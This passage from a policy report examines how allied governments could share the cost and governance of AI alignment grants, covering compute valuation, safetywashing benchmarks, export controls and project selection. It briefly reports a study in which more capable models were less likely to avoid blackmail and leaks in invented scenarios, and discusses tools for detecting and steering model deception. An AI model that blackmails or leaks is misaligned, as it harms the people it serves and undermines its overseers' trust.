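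The limited information available gives reason to doubt that allies are sharing the cost in any serious sense. Canada's contribution is about 2% of the fund, and OpenAI's is ten times as large. If the UK, Canada and Australia had split £15 million equally, Canada would have paid £5 million. If they had split it by the size of their economies, Canada would have paid more than £4 million. Australia may have given far more than Canada, but the government's announcement lists it only as one of many supporters.

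Canada's payment is also too small for the project to depend on it. If Canada left, the fund would lose enough to cover about half of one of its largest grants. The UK therefore has little financial reason to give Canada a say, and Canada could read the published results anyway.

Even a small contribution gave the Canadian AISI a formal role at the start, and officials who have already made one payment may find the next one easier to arrange. The fund has awarded grants in eight countries, but for now it is best described as a British-led fund with a lot of private support and modest help from allies. A government that wanted to turn it into a joint programme could begin by publishing each partner's contribution and agreeing on a formula for sharing the cost of the next round.

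The amount that comes from companies also matters for the choice of projects, since OpenAI alone supplied about a fifth of the total.

### Putting a value on computing

Business News Wales reported the AWS offer as "up to" £5 million, which is a ceiling. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* adds that Anthropic also supplies computing. These are contributions in kind, meaning goods or services given in place of money, and they are easy to overvalue. Suppose a company pledges up to £5 million in credits at its list prices, with invented figures for everything else:

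| What the fund counts | Calculation | Value (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Announced ceiling | 5.0 |
| Credits that researchers use | 60% of the pledge | 3.0 |
| The price of buying the same computing | 40% bulk discount on £3.0m | 1.8 |
| The company's cost of supplying it | 20% of £3.0m | 0.6 |

The fund should value the gift at £1.8 million in its accounts, because that is the most cash the gift could have saved it. Even this may be too high, because researchers use more computing when it is free than when they have to budget for it. If they would have bought only £1 million of computing, the gift has saved the fund only £1 million.

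When a company contributes computing time, its own cost is a better measure of its sacrifice than the market price. That cost is low if the machines would otherwise stand idle, but closer to the market price when computing is scarce and the company gives up a paying customer.

The way the credits are valued can change how much each side appears to be paying. If governments put in £5 million in cash and the company puts in these credits, the partners could announce an equal split of the cost. If the credits are counted at £1.8 million, the company is paying about 26% of the total.

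Credits also can't pay a salary, and usually work only with the donor's own service. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's service for training models. The credits are for safety research on models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are openly available. A team already doing that work on Tinker could treat them almost as cash, but mathematicians with no experiments to run would have no use for them.

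The largest recent pledge, and the least certain, came from the chipmaker Nvidia, which in October 2026 committed $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant, that is about seven times the size of the whole Alignment Project. But Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that the pledge consists of access to computing, that none of it was under contract, and that Nvidia had yet to settle the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms. It was also unclear how Nvidia had arrived at the figure.

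Nvidia would deliver the computing through its cloud partners in Britain, on its own chips. Most of it would go to the wider British safety community, and some to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. The planned research would use OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running AI agents. The computing could still be very valuable to researchers who can't afford large experiments, and a company can help safety research while promoting its products. But the British government should count the pledge as zero in any cost-sharing agreement until there is a contract.

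That contract should promise a quantity of computing, such as hours per year on a named type of chip, because a dollar value depends on the prices Nvidia's partners set. It should also let researchers use other software. For a joint programme, the government would also need the contract to let foreign members of a British team use the machines. The pledge is for UK research, so Canadian or Australian partners can't assume they will have access.

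### Putting a value on access to models

Access to a model that is already on sale has a price, so the fund can value it the same way it values computing. The Alignment Project's credits for commercial models are an example. Access to an unreleased model has no price, but it may be worth more to a researcher than anything else a company could give.

A company's internal models may be much more capable than the ones it sells. If so, outside researchers who receive only credits for public models cannot study the systems that most need study. Anthropic and OpenAI both support the Alignment Project, but the February announcement lists grants, computing and mentoring by UK AISI's scientists, and does not mention access to unreleased models.

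When a company contributes access to its models, the partners should write down the terms of that access rather than give it a value in pounds. Any figure would be arbitrary, and a company could use a high one to claim most of the credit for a programme after a few weeks of restricted testing. The terms should state which model the researchers can use, how long before release they can use it, whether they can examine its weights or only send it questions, and whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval. A company that let researchers examine the inside of its strongest model for six months could deserve more recognition than one that gave £5 million.

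Governments can also contribute access to models. UK AISI has already tested a preview of an Anthropic model, and sharing such access with an ally's researchers, if the developer agreed, might be worth more than another C$1 million. The time UK AISI's scientists spend mentoring grantees is easier to value, since the institute knows their hours and pay.

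## Choosing research topics and limiting capability leakage

A joint programme can make AI more dangerous in two ways, both called capability leakage. Governments may fund a project as safety research when its main effect is to make AI systems more capable. Or knowledge from good safety research may reach a partner, a rival or the public when it shouldn't. A funder can look for the first problem by measuring what a method does to a model. Preventing the second depends more on security, export law and publication decisions, and some obvious precautions backfire.

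### Why some safety methods improve performance

The standard example of safety research that also improves capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to post-train a language model. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. People like answers that are correct, clear and complete as well as polite and harmless, so the training rewards competence along with good behaviour, and a developer who adopts RLHF for safety also gets a better product.

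It is hard to predict which safety methods will also improve general capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collected the usual arguments about which topics count as safety research and found them a poor guide. For example, one can argue that resistance to hostile inputs has little to do with general ability, just as resistance to poison has little to do with human intelligence, or that a really intelligent system wouldn't be fooled. When Ren and colleagues measured it, more capable models did much better on an older test made of questions chosen to trip up earlier models, but no better at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards.

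### Measuring safety and ability together

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If B is the table of standardised scores, with one row per model, and v is the list of weights, then:

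ability of model i = (Bv)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. The study then ranked the models by ability and on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the ability ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and the study treated anything below 0.4 as low.

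| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model knows everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | People would like its answers | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 0.332 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It keeps to its safeguards | −0.314 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.668 |
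| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on the benchmark. Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a developer could raise them by training a bigger model and present the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They suggest that grants encourage it, because researchers seeking money from a safety fund have a reason to describe capability work as safety work. They don't measure how often this happens.

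*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding but makes it harder to apply. The study tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and its results held for models released both before and after October 2024. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked ability tests more closely than they tracked one another. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or wrongly refuses harmless ones, measured something separate. But benchmark labels were often misleading. For example, BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests.

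*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that how closely a safety test tracks general capability can depend on how the test is scored. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records they correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the team had tested just nine models. A worse problem is that a model that calls every record unsafe gets a headline score of 0.690 on R-Judge, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

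More capable models can also behave worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the models that knew more were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary signs of the same pattern in several other benchmarks. A fund therefore needs measurements from each project, because it can't assume that models will become safer as they become more capable, or rely on a fixed list of topics that are safe to pay for.

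These studies compare different models, whereas a funded team will usually change one model and measure the effect. This difference affects how useful a metric is. The Brier score, for example, measures how well a model's confidence matches its results. It works well for comparing techniques on one model, but across the language models in Ren and colleagues' study it had a correlation of 0.955 with plain accuracy. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to comparisons on a fixed model, because later work tends to drop such conventions, but a funder can make them a condition of the grant.

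Suppose that, across existing models, each extra unit of ability goes with 0.8 units of a safety score. If a method changes a model's ability by ΔC and its safety score by ΔS, the part of the safety gain that ability doesn't explain is:

R = ΔS − 0.8 × ΔC

The figures below are invented.

| Method | Change in ability (ΔC) | Change in safety score (ΔS) | Unexplained safety gain (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
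| A | +1.00 | +0.80 | 0.00 |
| B | +0.25 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| C | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.48 |

Method A has the biggest safety gain, but it is capability work, because any other way of making the model equally capable would probably have improved safety as much. Methods B and C both improve safety by more than their effect on capability would predict. C does so by slightly more than B, but it makes the model worse at its job, so fewer developers will want it. The fund should consider ΔC as well as R, since B would still make models more capable everywhere. It should also treat R as a rough guide, because the 0.8 would be estimated from a few dozen models at most, and Wang and colleagues' results show how much such an estimate can change.

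### Sharing knowledge with allies

The best available framework for leaks of knowledge comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues. The paper identifies four risks of joint work between rivals such as the United States and China. The work could advance the most capable AI worldwide. It could help the partner catch up or pull ahead. It could expose sensitive information, for example about weapons or a country's digital infrastructure. It could also give the partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

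They rated four areas of research against these risks, using their own judgement, not measurements. In the table, an arrow marks a suggested change for close allies.

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the partner relative to you | Exposes sensitive information | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate → minimal |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
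| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate → minimal | Moderate | Moderate → minimal/moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate → minimal | Moderate | Minimal/moderate → minimal |

Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. This rarely improves the system, but inspectors may learn about a data centre's security, and a partner could tamper with the verification tool to fake compliance later. Protocols are shared procedures, such as a common form for reporting accidents, and mostly record what everybody already knows.

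Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, which people can use for almost anything. Evaluations test what a model can do, so a good tester has to know how to get its best performance, and that skill is also valuable outside testing. For example, telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and the instruction is now built into some reasoning models. Tests for biological or cyber weapons also need specialist knowledge that governments guard closely.

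Joint research between allies carries the same risk of advancing AI worldwide as research between rivals, because a method that improves every model does so no matter who invented it. Helping the partner is much less of a concern and may even be welcome, although companies in allied countries still compete. A friendly government is also unlikely to sabotage a joint project, but shared infrastructure still carries some risk because a single researcher can misuse a shared computer or an outsider can steal a password.

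The ratings for sensitive information should probably stay the same, even though allies already share secrets. A trustworthy ally may still pass something on by accident, or share it with a third country that it trusts more than you do. The risk grows with the number of people involved. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each institution holding a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, and that leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is then about 4% with two institutions and 18% with ten. A programme should therefore limit how many institutions hold a secret, as well as which countries they are in.

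A partner in safety research can also pose an export-control risk. Singapore belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the network used Singaporean software in its first joint test. But *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names Singapore as one of five countries with a higher than normal risk that advanced chips will be diverted elsewhere. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips there, unless the chips are for American-owned companies that meet reporting rules. BIS may also downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. These rules don't stop Singaporean researchers from joining a project, but a programme that wants to build or rent a shared computer in Singapore will have more to check.

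Bucknall and colleagues' four areas leave out most of what an alignment fund pays for, including new training methods, interpretability and mathematical theory. A fund can still ask the same four questions about each project and add a fifth about onward transfer.

### Export controls and the freedom to publish

American export law covers technology and software as well as goods. It can apply when a researcher in Boston emails a file to a colleague in London, or shows it to a foreign student down the hall. Most academics never need a licence, because the law exempts fundamental research. According to *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the exemption covers work in science, engineering or mathematics that the researchers intend to publish and for which they have not accepted restrictions for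 commercial or national security reasons. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that the exemption doesn't depend on whether a journal accepts the paper.

A joint programme could easily lose this exemption by restricting publication as a precaution. Suppose the British government funds a team at an American university and asks for the right to approve its papers. The regulation allows a sponsor to check a draft for confidential information that the sponsor supplied, a short delay to protect a patent, and voluntary review by the US government. It has no similar provision for a foreign government that wants to block a dangerous result. On a plain reading, the team's work would stop qualifying as soon as the team accepted the British condition, and would not qualify again until the restriction was removed.

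Limits on who can join a team cause the same problem. According to Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, researchers lose the exemption if they accept restrictions based on citizenship. If allies worried about espionage admitted only their own citizens, the American part of the project would come under export controls, including when it shared its work with the allies' own researchers. A rule about where the institutions are based would probably avoid this.

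A team that loses the exemption may not need a licence, but somebody has to work out whether the technology is on the control list and who will receive it. According to Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, the export office usually determines the level of control, draws up a plan to reduce the risk and applies for a licence if necessary. A team sharing ordinary software with London may need nothing beyond the initial check, but that check will still delay its work.

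The exemption also covers only what the research produces, so any controlled technology a company gives the team stays controlled. For AI, this raises the question of whether model weights are controlled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that the requirement did not cover openly available models, or closed models weaker than the best open ones. The department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that it remained in the regulations a year later. The bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026.

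The special control on weights has gone, so a joint team has one less reason to need a licence for an unreleased American model. However, the US government could bring the control back, and a three-year grant should allow for that. The developer will also have its own conditions. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that if a team releases weights itself, nobody can take them back.

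American re-export rules can apply when controlled technology moves from London to a third country, and Britain, Canada and Australia have their own export laws. Each university in a joint team therefore needs to do its own check. At the University of California, Riverside, contract staff ask whether a project will send equipment or software abroad, and they check foreign partners against government lists of restricted parties. UC Riverside's *Export Compliance Plan Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021, revised 2025) tells them to alert the export office if a project involves a foreign government, emerging technology or limits on publication. An ordinary Alignment Project grant to an American university could meet two of those three conditions.

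### A screening procedure

The fund has to decide at the start whether each project will be restricted or open, because demanding a veto over publication later would put the American exemption at risk. If a project is likely to produce results that should stay secret, the partners should set it up as a restricted project with approved staff and any licences it needs. All other projects should be open, with researchers free to publish their results.

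| Stage | What the fund asks | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Application | What failure would this work make less likely? If developers adopted only the part that improves performance, what would be left? Who could learn something dangerous, including in third countries? Does the team need controlled technology, or face limits on publishing or hiring? | Open grant, grant with conditions, restricted project, or rejection |
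| Midway, or sooner if the plan changes | What has the method done to safety and to ability on the same model? Are there new partners, models or data? Has anything surprising happened? | Continue, change the plan, move part of the work to a restricted project, or stop |
| Before publication | Who could misuse this, and which details would help them most? | Comments that the researchers are free to ignore |

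The application questions should take two pages. The Alignment Project's first grants started at £50,000, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and a grant that size can't support weeks of legal work. Someone other than the scientific reviewers should read the answers, because a reviewer who is enthusiastic about the science may not notice that the work is mostly about making models faster.

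The midway check exists because research changes direction. The team should report its failures in detail, along with its scores. Navaie argues that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, since a safety claim has to rule those out. Most benchmarks won't supply this detail. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% score safety only as pass or fail, ignoring how serious each failure is.

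The check before publication is deliberately weak. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of how malicious people could use it, and the fund can ask for this with the draft. If the assessment finds a real danger, the researchers can choose to leave out the details, but the fund can't force them to. Under the American rules, whatever they hold back may then come under export control. Occasionally a team will publish something the fund would rather it had withheld, so the first check has to be good.

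### Three projects

Suppose researchers in Toronto and Boston want to build free software that finds the patterns that occur inside a model when it deceives a user, and lets people strengthen or weaken them. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research, which had no well-established benchmarks, so the team would have to measure for itself how the software affects a model's capabilities. If the team works only on openly available models and publishes everything, it should have little trouble with export law.

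The bigger worry is misuse. A government that can reduce a model's tendency to deceive may also be able to reduce its willingness to discuss a massacre. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, and *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests looking for safety methods that don't give anyone such fine control over a model's behaviour. The fund could first pay for the software that detects deception, then decide at the midway check whether to fund the part that changes behaviour. It should also reassess the project if a company offers the team an unreleased model.

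Theoretical projects are usually easier to handle. The Alignment Project supports the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who could prove a theorem about controlling AI without secret data or a private model. The proof would teach readers little about building a more capable model. Because both work at American universities and the British government leads the fund, an export office might want to review the contract, but their freedom to publish should satisfy it. The fund could approve a project like this on the two-page form and skip the midway check unless the plan changes.

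Some theory needs closer review than this. The midway check matters a great deal for the Stanford project on optimisers. If training has become faster but no more predictable, the fund should think hard before paying for further work.

The most difficult case is a test of whether a model knows things that would help someone make a biological weapon. Such a test is unlikely to be capability research presented as safety research, since more capable models do worse on tests of this kind. But a good set of questions and answers would be dangerous, because it would teach a reader something about making weapons and give anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to track their progress. A leak by an ally's scientists would be no less harmful than a leak by one's own.

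The partners could split the project between two teams. An open team would use harmless topics to work out how to write and score such tests, then publish the method. A small restricted team at one government institute would write the real questions and run them on other countries' models, returning only the scores. Bucknall and colleagues point to early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private, so the developer wouldn't have to see the questions and the institute might not have to hold the model. The restricted team would have to check whether it needs a licence before sharing biological technology across a border. The test should also include ordinary medical questions, because otherwise a model that refuses to discuss biology would be rated safe even though doctors couldn't use it.

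### The cost of strict screening

Many researchers would object that a screen like this excludes the most useful work. Safety methods often make a model slightly worse or harder to build, a drawback known as a safety tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a method when this tax is low. A method that improves performance has a negative tax, so companies will want it. RLHF spread through the industry partly for that reason, and a fund that rejected every method that improves performance would have rejected it. The fund would be left with methods that improve only safety and that nobody uses. A ban on sensitive topics would be just as bad, because governments badly need to test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons.

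The objection is correct about adoption. In the invented example above, if nine in ten developers used method B and two in ten used method C, B would do nearly four times as much for safety overall, despite its smaller effect on each model. But B would also make nine in ten models more capable, and nobody knows how to measure that drawback on the same scale as the safety benefit. People who expect very capable AI to be dangerous soon will give the capability gain a lot of weight, while others will think it was coming anyway.

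RLHF is also a poor test of the screen because companies had good commercial reasons to pay for it themselves. If a public fund had turned it down, very little would probably have changed. The better candidates are projects that would greatly improve safety but that no company would pay for, even if they help performance a bit.

How much good work the fund loses also depends on how it treats the projects its screen flags. Suppose that 10 of 100 applications are mainly capability work, and a fairly good screen flags eight of those and one in ten of the other 90. If the fund rejects everything flagged, it turns away nine good projects to stop eight bad ones. If it instead asks those 17 teams for a measurement on a fixed model, or offers to pay for only part of the work, most of the good ones can carry on. The fund should still reject flagged projects whose results would be dangerous in anyone's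 hands, even if it loses some good research, because it can't undo a mistake there.

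## Selecting projects and research partners

Allies who share the cost of a grant programme have to agree on whose experts will judge the proposals, whether one government can block a project that the other wants, and whether every team needs members from both countries. BIRD, BSF and the Alignment Project each handle these decisions differently.

### How BIRD and BSF choose projects

The American and Israeli companies that apply to BIRD together must be "unrelated", so a firm can't apply with its own subsidiary. BIRD Foundation's *Call for Proposals* set deadlines of 14 May 2026 for a summary and 9 July for a full proposal, with a decision due in September. The Israel Innovation Authority and the US standards agency NIST each appoint experts to review the proposals. BIRD's board, which is split evenly between the two countries, then decides, so a project needs some support from both sides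 to win a majority.

Besides requiring the 30% minimum share of the budget, the BIRD Foundation expects the companies to share the income from the product, and it reads their contract with each other before they sign it. It wants a real business partnership rather than a company with a foreign subcontractor.

American and Israeli scientists at universities, hospitals and other non-profit institutions apply to BSF with a joint proposal. BSF (2024) warns applicants that a scientific panel can reject a weak proposal without sending it out for review. Otherwise, three to five outside reviewers assess it, and a panel with members from both countries ranks it against the others. The foundation then funds proposals from the top of the ranking down.

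Each government appoints five members of BSF's board. The board decides how many grants to make, but BSF says it traditionally doesn't discuss individual proposals, so neither government has an obvious way to veto one. By contrast, the board of the German-Israeli Foundation (GIF), a similar fund, discusses its scientific council's recommendations and makes the final decision, according to GIF's *Reviewers & Review Process*. BSF's arrangement looks better for alignment research, because some of the most useful projects will embarrass a company that one of the governments would like to protect.

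BSF funds about a quarter of its applicants, which is roughly the most its board allows. A proposal normally needs an "Excellent" grade from most of its reviewers and a high score for cooperation. Some proposals meet this standard but still receive no funding. BSF has a standard letter for these cases, and teams can submit only these proposals a third time.

Haring reported success rates of 21%, 34%, 45% and 26% in four successive competitions in computer science, the BSF field closest to AI. The last had only 31 applicants, of whom about eight won, so one competition's rate is a poor guide to the next. Because BSF still alternates between fields, a computer scientist who missed the deadline in December 2024 had to wait until late 2026 to apply and will get an answer in July 2027.

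### One pool for every country

The Alignment Project accepts teams from any country, with or without foreign partners, subject to checks on their institution's finances and legal status. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage procedure. Applicants first sent a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve, 500 on what they would produce and 200 on the budget. AISI's own experts, called research sponsors, judged whether the work was relevant, feasible, new and usable, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to meet every criterion.

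Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to write a full application with a research sponsor's help. A separate panel assessed the applications, and a selection board made the decisions. Sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might have favoured proposals they had helped to write. A fund that screens for capability leakage could ask its detailed questions at this second stage, when far fewer teams remain.

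UK AISI has published the main results of the first round:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | – | – |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% | 7.5% |

The percentages in the last column are upper limits because there were more than 800 applications. The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winners were in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, but UK AISI's announcement doesn't give this figure. Without the number of applications from each country, readers can't tell whether the reviewers favoured some countries or whether most of the good proposals came from a few places.

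The Alignment Project's 7.5% success rate isn't really comparable with BSF's 25%. A BSF team has to find a foreign partner and write a full proposal before anyone looks at its idea, which puts off people with little chance of winning. The Alignment Project's first form was much quicker to fill in. Its process also wasted less of the applicants' time overall. It turned down 41 full applications to make 60 grants, or about 0.7 per grant, whereas BSF turns down about 300 proposals a year to make 100 grants, or three per grant.

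The first stage is the weak point. Under the official timetable, applications closed on 10 September 2025 and applicants were due to hear the outcome on 17 September. If UK AISI kept to these dates, its staff had a week to read up to a million words and reject seven out of eight applicants. UK AISI wanted people from other fields to apply, but a good proposal from an economist who has never written about alignment could easily lose to a weaker one that uses the right vocabulary.

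The fund could check for this at little expense by picking 20 rejected applications at random, inviting those teams to write full proposals and sending the proposals to the panel with the rest. If the panel wanted to fund even two of them, that would suggest that about 70 of the roughly 700 projects rejected at the first stage were fundable, more than the fund supported. A sample of 20 would give only a rough estimate, but it would show whether the first stage deserves more time.

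In February 2026 UK AISI announced that applications for a second round would open that summer, but the round didn't go ahead as planned. Applications are closed, and UK AISI now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although it expects to run other academic grants. This leaves no second-round awards or new rules to compare with the first round. UK AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again in a future round. BSF applicants can count on another competition, though they may have to wait two years for it.

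That leaves 41 teams with full proposals that experts have already assessed. An ally that wanted to fund alignment research quickly could, with the applicants' permission, ask UK AISI for the best of these proposals and skip most of the work of running a competition.

Canada's contribution to the pool was reserved for Canadian research, according to *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025). Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that the project chose four Canadian researchers and that the Canadian AISI's research programme paid for the two who work at Amii. If all four would have been chosen without the reservation, it only changed who paid for them. Otherwise, Canada used its own money to fund some weaker projects. The fund could find out which happened by ranking all the proposals before considering nationality.

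### One review or two

Since 2012 BSF and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) have run a joint programme with lead-agency review, in which one country's agency reviews proposals on behalf of both. The American partner applies to NSF, and the Israeli partner sends BSF the same proposal within a week. According to NSF's *Special Guidelines for Submitting Collaborative Proposals*, BSF checks that the Israeli scientist is eligible and has an active role, but it doesn't review or rank the proposal. BSF intends to fund the Israeli partner if NSF funds the American partner.

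The system is simple and fairly quick. NSF generally completes a review within six months, and computer scientists can apply in any year. NSF has no separate money for these international projects, so they have to beat ordinary American proposals. This removes the usual suspicion that they win because they face easier competition.

In return, Israel gives up most of its say over which projects it funds. Its Council for Higher Education budgeted 63 million shekels for the programme in fiscal year 2025, according to BSF's *Call for Collaborative Research Proposals in Computer and Information Sciences and Engineering* (2025). Yet Keith Dienes, an NSF programme director, told Israeli scientists that NSF "handles every aspect of the scientific review" (Dienes (2019), in *The NSF/BSF Program*). NSF officials make the decisions with advice from its panels, and they can consider matters such as whether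 the US government already supports the topic. Applicants should describe how their work will benefit American society, but describing benefits to Israel is optional.

BSF seems satisfied with the trade-off. Haring called the programme highly successful and said its success rates were high, but gave no figure. An earlier BSF notice in Bar-Ilan University's *News Flash* described the 2016 rates as "quite high" in most disciplines but not in molecular and cellular biology. BSF was encouraging people to apply in both cases, so it may have presented the rates favourably.

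The alternative is double review, in which each country's agency reviews every proposal and both must approve it. Suppose each agency approves 30 of 100 proposals. If their decisions were unrelated, both would approve only 30% of 30%, or nine proposals.

In practice reviewers agree more often than that, because some proposals really are better. Suppose that 20 of the 100 are excellent, and that each agency approves 70% of the excellent ones and 20% of the rest. Each still approves 30 in total. If the agencies make their mistakes independently, the results are:

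| Rule | Excellent projects approved | Other projects approved | Total | Share that are excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency decides for both | 14 | 16 | 30 | 47% |
| Both must approve | 10 | 3 | 13 | 75% |
| Either can approve | 18 | 29 | 47 | 39% |

Double review produces the best list, but it also rejects half of the excellent projects. This matters little if the fund can afford only 13 grants, but a fund with enough money for 30 would leave more than half of it unspent. Double review would also take longer. If each agency needed six months and the second waited for the first, applicants would wait a year.

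BSF's own panels may be the best compromise. Scientists from both countries judge each proposal, but they combine their views into one ranking, so an objection from one side lowers a proposal's rank without eliminating it. Allies could get a similar result from lead-agency review by putting their scientists on the lead agency's panel. NSF already lets Israelis serve on its panels. Britain could lead the review for an alignment fund, with Canadian and Australian scientists on the panel. Each government could keep a veto for specific reasons such as national security.

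The Alignment Project's rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria, but they don't specify what happens when funders disagree. If any funder can pay for a project that the others turn down, the fund is using the "either" rule and will support more unusual ideas, good and bad. If one funder's low score is enough to reject a project, the fund is using double review with more than a dozen reviewers.

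### Topics that two governments choose

BIRD Cyber comes close to double review. The American and Israeli agencies that fund it each name their own reviewers and send a representative to a committee, which meets once a year and sends its choices to BIRD's board. The two agencies also choose the topics, so the programme is a useful test of what happens when governments decide in advance what research they want.

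The agencies published five topics in September 2024. According to the BIRD Foundation, the board approved two projects on 15 May 2025. One protects hospitals' medical images, and the other detects attempts to hijack internet traffic by corrupting the routing information that networks exchange. The board approved no projects on the other three topics, which were threats hidden in encrypted traffic, online enrolment of face images, and AI tools for cybersecurity. The governments therefore got no work on AI, although they had agreed that they wanted it.

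BIRD Cyber has approved only six projects since 2022, and companies had signed contracts for four of them by the end of 2025. By then, projects had received about $2 million of the $5 million from the two governments. BIRD's general programme, which accepts proposals on almost any civilian technology, approved five projects in December 2024 and another five in September 2025.

| Programme | Start of the count | Decision | Approximate time |
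|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD general programme | Summaries due, 14 May 2026 | September 2026 | 4 months |
| Alignment Project | Applications due, 10 September 2025 | Announced 19 February 2026 | 5 months |
| NSF-BSF | Application | When NSF completes its review | Up to 6 months, in general |
| BSF | Applications due, 4 December 2024 | July 2025 | 7 months |
| BIRD Cyber | Call published, September 2024 | 15 May 2025 | 8 months |

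The comparison is a little unfair to BIRD Cyber, because its eight months include the time companies had to find partners and write proposals. The Alignment Project had planned to tell applicants by 19 November 2025, so its winners may have known the results well before the public did.

It's hard to know why BIRD Cyber approved so few projects. Perhaps few companies applied, the reviewers were strict, or the money ran short. Narrow topics probably contributed, since a company needed the right idea and a willing partner in the other country during the few months when the call was open. A topic can also become outdated while two departments negotiate it, especially in AI.

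A joint alignment fund should not divide its money between fixed topics. The Alignment Project published a list of research priorities, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that the fund was open to other new ideas relevant to AI safety. If ministers insist on choosing topics, they could reserve part of the budget for those topics and give any unspent money to the best proposals on other topics.

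### Requiring a foreign partner

BIRD and BSF reject any team without a partner in the other country. The best argument for this rule is that people in different places know different things. A mathematician in Canada may have a theory about when AI models deceive their users, while a British team has the computers and the models to test it. BSF (2021) asks its reviewers to look for this kind of fit by judging whether the two laboratories' work is interdependent and whether the results will be worth more than what the two sides could achieve separately.

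Researchers may find a partner simply to qualify. Haring told applicants to the NSF-BSF programme that both partners should be "full partners, not just figureheads", which suggests that BSF had seen some partners who were partners in name only. BSF counts it against a team if one side clearly took no part in writing the proposal. It also judges past collaborations mainly by their joint publications, and a team that produced none may find it harder to win another grant. Checking publications is sensible, but it isn't a strong test, because scientists can put a colleague's name on a paper as a favour.

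A partner who does nothing wastes part of the grant, but one who does half the work badly can ruin the whole project. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project succeeds only if both of its halves do, and that a London team has an 80% chance of completing the first. The chance of completing the second half would be 80% with an expert partner, 40% with a partner found in a hurry, and 30% if the London team did it without the necessary skills.

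| Who does the second half | Chance of success if the London team lacks the skills | Chance of success if it has them |
|---|---|---|
| The London team | 24% | 64% |
| An expert partner abroad | 64% | 64% |
| A partner found in a hurry | 32% | 32% |

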